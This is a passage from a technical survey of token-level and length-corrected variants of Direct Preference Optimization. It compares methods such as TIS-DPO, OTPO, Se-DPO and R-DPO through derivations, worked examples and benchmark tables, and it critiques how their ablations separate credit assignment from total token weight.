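Fixing the state weight $w_t$ at 1 reduced the Llama average to 68.37, which is still above TDPO's 67.91 and about halfway between DPO and the full method. The state weight therefore seems to account for about half of the gain over DPO, and the comparison at every position and the averaging over the shorter response for the other half. No run separates these last two changes, so the results don't show whether their half of the gain comes from better credit assignment or from equal token weight.

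In theory, the two variants estimate different corrections, although the paper explains their near tie by saying that both estimate the same one. Because $\beta\log Z(s)$ equals the reference model's value $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ plus $\beta$ times the forward KL divergence, their margins differ by how much better one prefix already is than the other. In the example about Australia, that difference is the whole reward. The near tie suggests either that this part of the correction matters little on real data or that the small network estimates it poorly.

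On 160 MT-Bench items, TBPO-Q had a win rate of 73–77% against DPO, 66–68% against TDPO and 70–72% against TIS-DPO, depending on the judge. The two judges agreed on about 71% of verdicts. On 200 HH prompts, TBPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 95–98% of the time, compared with 86–88% for DPO and about 90% for TDPO. These responses are weak opponents, since even the SFT model beat them 87–91% of the time. TBPO's answers were shorter than those of the other methods.

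Swapping the labels on 10% of the training pairs lowered TBPO's Llama average by about three points, but the other methods were not tested this way. Training took 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO, 2 hours 29 minutes for TDPO, just over 2 hours 30 minutes for TBPO-A and 2 hours 52 minutes for TBPO-Q. TIS-DPO, which first trains two auxiliary models, took 5 hours 40 minutes.

### Autoregressive DPO and the length of the feedback

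Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, arrive at a similar loss from another direction. They note that the standard derivation of DPO brings in token-by-token generation only at the end, after it has applied the Bradley–Terry model to complete responses. Their method, ADPO, defines a reward for every prefix first and multiplies the preferences at all positions. The result moves DPO's sum outside the logarithm:

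$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big(\beta q^w_t - \beta q^l_t\big)\right]$$

This is close to TBPO with a logistic loss, $w_t$ fixed at 1, and no division by length. The objection to multiplying position-level preferences applies to it equally.

ADPO's main contribution on length is that it distinguishes the token length of a response, which is its number of tokens, from its feedback length, which is the number of separate comparisons the loss makes. DPO has a feedback length of 1 for every response, while the loss above makes one comparison per token. A loss can also have a feedback length between these two.

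Oi and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the feedback length. One divides responses into windows of a fixed number of tokens and pads the shorter response with end tokens. The other divides both responses into the same number of roughly equal parts, so the middle of a short response is compared with the middle of a long one. The second method needs no padding and discards nothing, but a 200-token response still contributes 200 log-ratios, each with a weight of 1. Changing the feedback length changes how credit is assigned but not the total token weight.

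They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with different numbers of parts. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 0.8, were:

| Parts per response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 40.3 |
| 2 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 44.1 |
| 128 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 44.6 |
| 512 | 44.7 |

Splitting an answer into sixteen parts already gives most of the improvement, and each part of a 320-token answer would be 20 tokens long, so the improvement does not require judging single tokens. Separate comparisons may help because they keep driving updates after DPO's single sigmoid would have weakened them. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over a response and uses no reference model, reached 44.7 in the same set-up, so ADPO's best result is hard to distinguish from that of a method with no token-level comparisons.

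For mathematics, Oi and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K problems with 256 parts per response. ADPO was more accurate than DPO on all four, by 1.1 to 3.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 3.0 on MATH. They also measured the average length of the answers:

| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH, DPO | MATH, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 317.8 | 342.8 | 869.7 | 917.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 391.2 | 518.5 | 895.2 | 2192.3 |
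| Qwen3 8B | 299.7 | 294.9 | 513.8 | 525.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 257.7 | 280.8 | 682.6 | 662.9 |

The paper describes ADPO's answers as slightly longer. This is fair for most of the table, where six of the eight averages rose, but Gemma's answers to MATH problems became almost two and a half times as long, while accuracy rose by 1.4 points. The paper's explanation is that comparing every prefix encourages a model to spell out its intermediate steps. No experiment tests this, and the paper gives no lengths for the conversational models.

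When Oi and colleagues applied the same change to cDPO, a method that adjusts the weights of critical tokens in wrong solutions, it had the opposite effect. Answers became shorter in seven of eight cases, and the Llama model's average answer length on MATH fell from 1,859.7 to 847.0. They suggest that cDPO lets a model dilute its penalties by writing more steps, and that applying the penalties part by part prevents this.

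So comparing responses in smaller pieces has no consistent effect on length. ADPO keeps the total token weight of DPO and mostly lengthened answers, while TBPO equalises it and produced shorter ones. Total token weight may therefore affect length more than the size of the pieces does. But this contrast is only suggestive, because the experiments used different tasks and data, and $\beta$ was 1 for ADPO's mathematics models and 0.1 for TBPO.

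## Weighting tokens by their estimated importance

Another family of methods keeps DPO's single comparison between two responses but multiplies each token's log-ratio by an estimate of that token's importance. The methods differ in how they estimate importance and in which tokens they weight more heavily. They also give responses different total weights, so a better result does not necessarily mean that a method found the right tokens.

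### The weighted loss

In the earlier notation, where $q_t$ is a token's log-ratio and $\omega_t$ its weight, these methods minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\omega} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\omega)\big], \qquad m_\omega = \beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\omega^w_t\, q^w_t - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\omega^l_t\, q^l_t\right)$$

If a method holds the weights fixed during an update, it pushes on token $t$ with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\omega)\,\omega_t$. A weight of 2 therefore doubles the push relative to a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 removes it.

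A large weight also reduces how far a token's probability must move from the reference. The token's implicit reward is now $\beta\,\omega_t\, q_t$, so a token with a weight of 2 needs only half the log-ratio to represent the same reward. Doubling the weight is formally the same as doubling $\beta$ for that token, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The stronger push from a large weight probably still matters more in practice, because published runs of these methods typically make a single pass over the data and labels on whole responses do not determine the reward of any one token.

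### Favouring tokens typical of good answers

TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling) starts from an imaginary dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every position, so there would be no reason to treat tokens differently. Real data lacks this property, so the method uses importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. *TIS-DPO* shows that the ideal distribution closest to the real one is the real one divided by $k\,e^{\mu r}$, where $r$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants. The derivation then follows TDPO's, and this factor becomes the weight on each log-ratio.

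Since nobody knows $r$, the method estimates it from two models with opposite preferences, $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$:

$$\omega_t = k\,\exp\!\left(\mu\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; L,\; U\right)\right)$$

The clamp keeps the estimate between $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$. By default, $k$ is 1, and $\mu$ is 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. A token that is more likely under the positive model therefore gets a large weight in a chosen response and a small one in a rejected response. The weights can range from 0.61 to 4.48 in chosen responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. They are not normalised, so the chosen response can have a much larger total weight than a rejected response of the same length.

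There are three ways to build the contrasting pair. The first takes the least compute and gives one model two opposite system prompts, such as instructions to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. The second fine-tunes one copy of the model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels.

The derivation treats the weight as the same for every candidate token at a position, but the formula makes it depend on the token. The weights are therefore better seen as a heuristic and judged by experiment.

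TGDPO needs only one extra model, which is the result of an ordinary DPO run. If $\hat r_t$ is the implicit reward that this finished model assigns to a token, the weights are

$$\omega^w_t = 1 + \alpha\,\hat r^{\,w}_t, \qquad \omega^l_t = 1 - \alpha\,\hat r^{\,l}_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. The total token weight is the response's length plus or minus $\alpha$ times its implicit reward.

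With the reported settings, these weights would be almost uniform. In the run that *TGDPO* analyses most closely, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the guiding model had a $\beta$ of 0.01. In a chosen response, a token that DPO had made ten times as likely would get a weight of 1.012. Weights this close to uniform could hardly affect training, yet the paper's training loss fell much faster with larger values of $\alpha$. The experiments may have scaled the guidance differently from the formula.

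The derivation also leaves a partition function at every position. *TGDPO* drops these terms because they do not depend on the trained model and the sigmoid rises with its argument. This is sound for a single pair, but over a whole dataset it changes each pair's sigmoid weight and therefore how much that pair counts. Zhao and colleagues' Se-DPO has the same problem, and they acknowledge that the terms do not cancel and call their loss an approximation.

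A method can also train on only some of the tokens. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, propose SePO, which trains a small "oracle" model with DPO on part of the data and scores every token by the oracle's log-ratio. The main model, which can have up to 16.8 times as many parameters as the oracle, then trains only on the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in chosen responses and the lowest-scoring 30% in rejected ones. In the main model's loss, SePO replaces log-ratios with log-probabilities and averages them over the selected tokens, so every response has the same total weight.

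To motivate the selection, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 assign rewards to the tokens of 1,000 samples. In an instruction-following dataset, the top 35.6% of tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the reward. In a question-answering dataset, roughly the top half accounted for the same share.

Other methods use different signals to choose tokens. ConfPO, which *TD-DPO* includes in its comparisons, focuses on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Zhao and colleagues describe SparsePO as learning a sparse mask over the tokens during training. T-REG infers token rewards by comparing a model's own rewrites of a response, and uses those rewards to regularise training rather than to weight tokens.

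### Favouring what the responses share

OTPO gives more weight to tokens whose content the two responses share, rather than to tokens that separate them. Li and colleagues argue that this shared content is more likely to address the question, much as the most common of several sampled answers is more likely to be right. They expect this to hold best when the same model wrote both responses.

To find the shared content, OTPO uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another. Every token nominally has one unit of mass. Moving mass from token $i$ of the chosen response to token $j$ of the rejected one costs $M_{ij}$, the distance between the model's last-layer representations of the two tokens. The transport plan $\Gamma$ minimises

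$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Gamma\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mathbf{1}\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Gamma^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mathbf{1}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the transport cost, and the second spreads mass over several matches. The last term penalizes any token that moves more or less than one unit of mass, so a token without a close counterpart can move less. A token's weight is the total mass it sends or receives. OTPO then rescales the weights in each response to sum to the length of the shorter response.

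A short preference pair shows how much this differs from TIS-DPO. Suppose the chosen response to the earlier question about Australia is "It is Canberra" and the rejected one is "It is Sydney", with one token per word. The log-ratio between TIS-DPO's two models is 0 for "It" and "is", +1 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Sydney". The clamp raises −1 to −0.5, so the weights of the two cities are $e^{1} = 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$.

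In OTPO, "It" and "is" follow the same text in both responses, so each word has the same representation in both, and the distance between its two copies is zero. We assume that the distance between the two cities is 1 and that all other distances are too large for any mass to move. With Li and colleagues' settings for UltraFeedback, $\epsilon_1 = 1$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.2$, the mass moved between the two cities is $e^{-1/(1+2\times 0.2)} = 0.49$ times the mass moved between the two copies of a shared word.

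| Token | DPO | TIS-DPO | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| It (either response) | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| is (either response) | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Canberra | 1 | 2.72 | 0.59 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1.65 | 0.59 |
| Total, chosen | 3 | 4.72 | 3 |
| Total, rejected | 3 | 3.65 | 3 |

Now suppose training has brought the log-ratio of "Canberra" to +0.2 and "Sydney" to −0.2. The shared words have the same log-ratios and the same weights in both responses, so they cancel. The margin is $0.40\beta$ under DPO, $0.87\beta$ under TIS-DPO and $0.24\beta$ under OTPO. Here OTPO has moved weight from the only words that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one to words that have no effect on the loss.

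OTPO makes more sense when two responses give the same answer in different wording. In Li and colleagues' example, both responses name Paris as the capital of France. The chosen response states it plainly and adds a short description, while the rejected one hedges with "I guess" and lists French writers. OTPO gives "Paris" a weight of 1.24 in the chosen response and 1.13 in the rejected one. It gives "guess" 0.70 and the tokens in the writers' names between 0.55 and 0.77.

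OTPO thus gives the digression less weight and focuses on how each response states the answer. But the hedging and the digression are plausible reasons for the rejection, and OTPO weakens the penalty on both. It also penalizes "Paris" more heavily in the rejected response, where the word is correct. Weighting by similarity doesn't always favor the tokens that carry the meaning. In the chosen response, the opening "The" (1.48) and the comma after "Paris" (1.28) both get more weight than "Paris" itself.

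TD-DPO, from the study of autism intervention dialogue, uses the reverse rule. It leaves the token weights in the chosen response unchanged and compares the two responses to find where the rejected one differs. Tokens in those parts get a weight of 2, and shared tokens get a weight of 0.5. The study tested whether models wrongly went along with a child's mistakes or evasions. The table shows the share of 182 replies that an expert judged to have avoided this.

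| Method | Llama 3 8B (%) | Yi 1.5 9B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.67 | 81.32 | 87.91 |
| ConfPO | 71.98 | 70.33 | 69.78 |
| OTPO | 78.57 | 82.42 | 91.20 |
| TD-DPO | 89.01 | 90.66 | 92.86 |

Weighting the differences worked best on all three models, though only by a small margin on Qwen. ConfPO did worse than DPO throughout. *TD-DPO* attributes this to low-probability tokens overlapping only about 60% with the problematic ones.

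The training data suited TD-DPO unusually well. A language model made each pair by rewriting one reply with as few changes as possible, so the words that differed were usually the ones that mattered. Without the requirement for minimal changes, TD-DPO's score on Qwen, with GPT-4.1 as judge, fell from 92.31% to 87.91%. OTPO's fell only from 90.11% to 89.01%, which put it slightly ahead. Two independently written answers differ almost everywhere, so comparing their wording reveals little about which words mattered.

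### Credit that changes during training

The methods so far estimate a token's importance from models other than the one being trained, or from how similar two texts are. Se-DPO (August 2026) estimates it from the training run itself. Zhao and colleagues, who call the weights "credit", argue that any fixed estimate becomes outdated as the model learns.

They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO on 2,000 pairs and followed 200 samples through 15 checkpoints. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training were still in the top group late in training. In a separate run with Se-DPO, the top fifth of tokens by credit overlapped by 33.6% between the early and final checkpoints, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

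The ranking of tokens shifts a good deal during training, but this is weak evidence that the importance of particular tokens changed. Every log-ratio starts at zero, so an early ranking is partly noise, and the log-ratios may take time to reflect a token's importance.

To set the credit, Zhao and colleagues treat each token's implicit reward as a noisy measurement of a true reward $r^*_t$, with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. They look for the weights that minimise the variance of the weighted sum while keeping the total signal, $\sum_t c_t |r^*_t|$, fixed. If the noise is independent across tokens, the answer is

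$$c_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token with a reward of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.25 would get twice the credit of one with a reward of 0.2 and a variance of 1. Neither quantity can be observed, so Se-DPO substitutes the size of the current implicit reward for $|r^*_t|$ and the reference model's entropy for the noise. The entropy is high where the reference model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A neural network with 16 hidden units combines the two numbers into a weight and is trained alongside the language model. For roughly the first 4% of training, all weights stay at 1.

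The entropy closely tracked the noise estimate, which was the variance of a token's implicit reward across checkpoints in the second half of training (rank correlation 0.86). Elsewhere in the argument, the same kind of change in reward counts as useful evolution rather than noise.

Se-DPO also ignores the sign of the reward. If training has made a token in a chosen response less likely, TIS-DPO and TGDPO would normally reduce the token's weight, but Se-DPO raises it as much as if training had made the token more likely by the same amount.

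Zhao and colleagues say a large credit lets the model move further from the reference at that token, but their derivation gives the reverse. They define credit as $\beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the strength of the KL penalty at position $t$. Their formula for the reward multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta_t$, so the weight in the loss should be $\beta_t/\beta$, the inverse of the credit. A larger credit still means a larger push during training, so the method may work as intended even though the derivation does not support it.

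Finally, Se-DPO divides the weights of each response by their mean. Zhao and colleagues say that the network could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking every weight towards zero. Shrinking the weights would actually bring the loss on each pair to $\log 2$, its starting value. Once most margins are positive, the network could lower the loss more by inflating the weights, which dividing by the mean also prevents.

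Because the weights average 1, they add up to 200 for a 200-token response and 100 for a 100-token response, as in DPO. Se-DPO changes only how credit is spread within each response, so the imbalance between long and short responses remains.

| Method | Source of the weights | Extra cost | Total token weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Two models with opposite preferences | About three times DPO's computation, unless prompts create the contrast | Not fixed |
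| TGDPO | Token rewards from a finished DPO model | One earlier DPO run | Length, adjusted by the response's reward |
| SePO | Token rewards from a small DPO-trained model | Training the small model | The same for every response |
| OTPO | Similarity between the responses' tokens | A small optimisation problem for each pair | Length of the shorter response |
| Se-DPO | Current implicit rewards and the reference model's entropy | 7% more training time | The response's own length |

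### Gains over DPO

The largest reported gains are in safety, from TIS-DPO. The table shows the percentage of LLaMA 2 7B's answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled safe after the model was trained on each of two datasets.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| TIS-DPO, contrasting prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| TIS-DPO, contrasting fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 81.4 |
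| TIS-DPO, contrasting DPO models | 96.7 | 92.6 |

GPT-4 preferred the last version's answers to DPO's 79.3% of the time on the first dataset and 83.8% on the second. The rows for TDPO and contrasting prompts are identical here and on six other scores, which looks like a copying error. On Mistral 7B, contrasting prompts did slightly worse than DPO, so that version shows no clear benefit on these datasets.

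Safety may suit token weighting unusually well, since a few words can turn a refusal into compliance. *TIS-DPO* still reports a rise in the MT-Bench score from 6.6 to 7.3 on the broader UltraFeedback data. But in Nguyen and colleagues' later comparison, the method beat DPO by only 0.4 and 0.6 points on average across six benchmarks.

TGDPO and Se-DPO share a test set-up. For each UltraFeedback prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct generated five responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The table gives raw win rates and MT-Bench scores using each of two reward models, ArmoRM and PairRM. "Frozen credit" is a version of Se-DPO that computes the weights once and keeps them fixed.

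| Method | AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | MT-Bench, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | MT-Bench, PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 | 41.7 | 30.4 | 8.0 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.5 | 7.9 | 43.9 | 34.3 | 8.0 |
| Frozen credit | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 | 42.3 | 31.2 | 8.0 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 7.4 |

Se-DPO has the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and it still leads when length is controlled for. With ArmoRM, its length-controlled win rate was 47.4%, against 40.1% for TGDPO and 38.2% for DPO. All the DPO and TGDPO figures in the table match those in *TGDPO* to the last digit, so Zhao and colleagues evidently reused them. Part of the gap could come from differences in how the two groups ran the judge.

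Se-DPO was less dominant on smaller models, where Zhao and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 4.6 points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and by 3.6 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, but TGDPO scored higher than Se-DPO on the Llama model.

On MT-Bench, however, Se-DPO scored lower than DPO, with 6.9 against 8.2 using ArmoRM and 7.4 against 8.0 using PairRM. Both Se-DPO scores were below the 7.9 of the model before preference training. With PairRM, Se-DPO scored at least 9.4 on writing, role-play, science and humanities, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that average ratings and pairwise wins measure different things. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with ArmoRM the win rate on MT-Bench also fell, from 46.3% to 40.0%. They give no breakdown by subject for DPO, but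 a method that makes prose more appealing and reasoning less accurate would produce this pattern.

OTPO's gains are smaller and depend on the data. Li and colleagues found that its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.2 points higher than DPO's for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback prompts, and 1.7 points higher with the HelpSteer2 dataset. For a smaller Llama, the gains on the two datasets were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Two human experts compared each method's answers to 50 questions with the original 8B model's. They gave OTPO win rates of 62% and 64%, and DPO 46% and 50%. Their verdicts correlated only weakly (0.37).

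The 8B model that gave OTPO its best result also became less accurate on GSM8K, falling from 75.6% before preference training to 70.5%, while DPO left it at 75.0%. In a separate test on TL;DR, OTPO's summaries beat the starting model's 72% of the time and DPO's did so 55% of the time, but the test rewarded brevity as well as quality because it counted every summary of more than 48 words as a loss.

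Yang and colleagues report that SePO, training on a selected 30% of the tokens, beat competing methods on three benchmarks. SePO also drops the reference model and averages over tokens, so that comparison does not show how much the token selection contributed.

### Tests of the weights themselves

A weighted method can beat DPO for reasons unrelated to finding important tokens. An experiment that changes only the weights can show whether this happened.

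When *TIS-DPO* set every weight to 1, the share of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF dropped from 96.7% to 74.9%, about the same as DPO's. Removing only the method's TDPO-like KL term lowered the share to 95.3%. The weights therefore account for nearly all of the gain. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since DPO reached only 79.8% when trained for three times as long.

Random weights brought the share down to 21%, but the paper drew them from between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits of the clamp, rather than from the range of the actual weights. About a quarter would be negative, and a negative weight trains the model against a chosen token or in favour of a rejected one. Shuffling the actual weights among the tokens would have been a fairer test of whether it is essential to find the right tokens.

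There is better evidence that TIS-DPO's weights are informative. When GPT-4 picked out the words that made responses harmless, those words ranked on average at the 88th percentile by weight with DPO-trained models, the 78th with fine-tuned models and the 69th with contrasting prompts. The three versions ranked in the same order on safety. Swapping the labels on 20% of the training pairs also made the version using DPO-trained models 3.5 points worse, compared with 9.2 for DPO.

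None of these tests isolates the effect of the total weight, which tends to be larger for chosen responses. *TIS-DPO* reports that the weighted reward of chosen responses rose during training on TL;DR, while under DPO the reward of chosen responses fell. Better credit assignment could cause this, but so could giving every chosen token more weight. A run with one constant weight for all chosen tokens and a smaller one for all rejected tokens would distinguish these explanations.

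The most relevant test of TGDPO replaced the guiding model. A DPO model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ had a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 41.7% of one trained with $\beta = 0.01$, yet TGDPO did almost equally well with guidance from either (42.8% and 43.9%). *TGDPO* presents this as robustness to the quality of the token rewards, but the same result would also be expected if the token rewards hardly mattered.

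Se-DPO's main test compares it with frozen credit. On AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM, frozen credit added 0.4 points to DPO's win rate, while Se-DPO added 9.8. Zhao and colleagues conclude that credit has to change with the model. But they froze it at the end of the warm-up, after about 4% of training, when the model had learned very little. This shows that early credit is poor, but leaves open whether fixed credit from a fully trained model would do as well as Se-DPO. TGDPO uses fixed credit from a fully trained model, and it beat frozen credit on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four settings that Zhao and colleagues tested.

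The results of a warm-up test are also less clear than the main comparison. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, switching on the credit only halfway through training lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.8% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed, from 32.6% to 32.5%. Using the implicit reward alone still beat DPO. Dividing it by the entropy with a fixed formula was not consistently better than using one signal.

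Only Li and colleagues tested credit and total weight separately. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts with uniform or transport weights, and with each response's total set either to its own length or to the shorter length. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Weights within a response | Total equals own length | Total equals shorter length |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.14 (DPO) | 52.60 |
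| Optimal transport | 48.51 | 53.37 (OTPO) |

Equalising the totals added 4.5 points with uniform weights and 4.9 with transport weights. Optimal transport added 0.4 points with unequal totals and 0.8 with equal ones. Equalising the totals with uniform weights therefore produced about 85% of OTPO's gain over DPO, without estimating the importance of any token. A simpler similarity measure, which compared each token with the average of the other response, reached 53.28, so the transport plan barely improved on it.

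## Corrections based only on length or position

Several methods change how length affects DPO without estimating which tokens made a response better. R-DPO and similar methods add a length term to the margin and keep every token's weight at 1. Length-normalised DPO, SimPO, SamPO, POET, LD-DPO and D2PO instead change the token weights, using only the length of a response or the position of a token. REFA acts on the probability of the end token.

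### A term for length in the margin

R-DPO, the method that Park and colleagues proposed alongside their measurements of DPO's verbosity, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token. The best model is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward and following the same steps as for DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

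where $m$ is DPO's margin. The sign can look wrong, because a longer chosen response raises the total. But the loss uses this total to explain the label. If the length term already explains part of a preference, the log-ratios have less left to explain, and the model learns less from the pair.

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair with responses of 200 and 100 tokens has a length term of +1 if the chosen response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. At the start of training, the corresponding sigmoid weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the pair's gradient gets 2.7 times as much weight when the chosen response is shorter. Park and colleagues compare this to a separate learning rate for each pair. R-DPO keeps DPO's unequal total token weights and offsets them by changing how much each pair counts.

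The R-DPO experiments used Pythia 2.8B, and GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same $\beta$, the length penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger gains, close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR, come from comparing R-DPO models with a small $\beta$ to DPO models with a $\beta$ of 0.5 that gave answers of similar length.

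That comparison changes two settings at once. A large $\beta$ keeps answers short by holding the whole model close to the reference, whereas the R-DPO models had moved significantly further from it. The result shows that a length penalty is a better way to get short answers than a large $\beta$, but not that the penalty by itself improves answers.

A longer run on HH is more favourable to R-DPO. Over two passes through the data, its answers barely lengthened and its win rate kept rising, whereas DPO's win rate peaked early. By the end, R-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the divergence from the reference model. The penalty limited verbosity, but length still explained a large share of the implicit reward on the models' own answers.

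### Fitting the length term to the labels

The right $\alpha$ depends on the data, because the length term grows with every extra token. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, replace it with a number that training fits to the labels. An attribute indicator $\delta$ is 1 if a response has some declared attribute and 0 otherwise, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m + \theta_b(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

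Here $\theta_b$ estimates how strongly the annotators favour the attribute. For length, the fitted value was between 0.7 and 0.8, and $\delta$ is 1 if a response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. A pair with 200 and 100 tokens therefore gets about the same adjustment as a pair with 500 and 100. Under R-DPO, the second adjustment would be four times the first.

Ferrara and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged about 10,000 pairs of responses. The gap in the table is the accuracy of a model's implicit reward in predicting labels on pairs where one response is long by this definition, minus its accuracy on other pairs.

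| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B, tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one shared $\theta_b$ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added, and R-DPO removed 77–89% of it. Ferrara and colleagues argue that R-DPO went too far, because they read its negative gap as a preference for the shorter response. But if the annotators favour long answers, a model that ignores length should also have a negative gap. Suppose the better response leads by 1 and the annotators add a bonus of 1 for length. When the two responses are equally long, the better one wins 73% of the time. When their lengths differ, it wins 88% of the time if it is longer and 50% if it is shorter.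 The average of those two rates is 69%, which is 4 points below 73% and gives a gap of −0.04, almost the same as R-DPO's. R-DPO may therefore have removed the right amount of length, and BA-DPO too little.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that no set of votes can show whether an attribute really makes answers better or annotators all overrate it. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the preference for length is legitimate.

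R-DPO's length penalty is also easy to set too high. With $\alpha = 0.02$, answers on MultiPref fell to 138 tokens, and 70% of them used markdown, compared with 62% under DPO. Ferrara and colleagues see this as an example of the substitution Lamparth and colleagues described, in which correcting one bias strengthens another.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Verbosity gets worse when developers repeat DPO on a model's own answers. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started with OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,376 characters. The first round used existing responses. In each later round, the latest model wrote two answers to every prompt and a reward model chose between them. After three rounds of ordinary DPO, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of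 GPT-4's.

Each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty limits drift within a round but not across rounds. If the reward model gives longer answers even slightly higher scores, every round can add to the length.

iLR-DPO corrects for length by adding R-DPO's length term, with $\alpha = 0.02$, from the second round onwards. For the pair with 200 and 100 tokens, this shifts the margin by 2, so at the start of a round the pair gets more than seven times as much weight if the shorter response is the chosen one than if the longer one is. Answer length stayed close to 2,000 characters in all three rounds.

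| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on fixed data | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds of iLR-DPO | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The length term lowered the raw win rate and raised the length-controlled one, as would be expected if part of the raw score came from length. But on Arena-Hard, DPO on fixed data did better than repeated DPO, with or without the length term. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell, from 73.7% after the first round of iLR-DPO to 65.8% after the third. The paper doesn't report this figure for repeated DPO without the length term, so it is unclear whether the length term or the repetition caused the drop.

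### Averaging over tokens

Length-normalised DPO replaces the sum of log-ratios with their mean. With $\bar q_w$ and $\bar q_l$ for the mean log-ratio per token in each response, the margin is

$$m_{\mathrm{LN}} = \beta\,(\bar q_w - \bar q_l)$$

Each token is weighted by $1/|y|$, so the weights in each response sum to 1. Because these weights are small, $\beta$ has to be larger. *Limite 1B* uses $\beta = 5$, as does the Olmo 2 experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026). At that value, the strength per token, $\beta/|y|$, is 0.025 in a 200-token response and 0.05 in a 100-token one.

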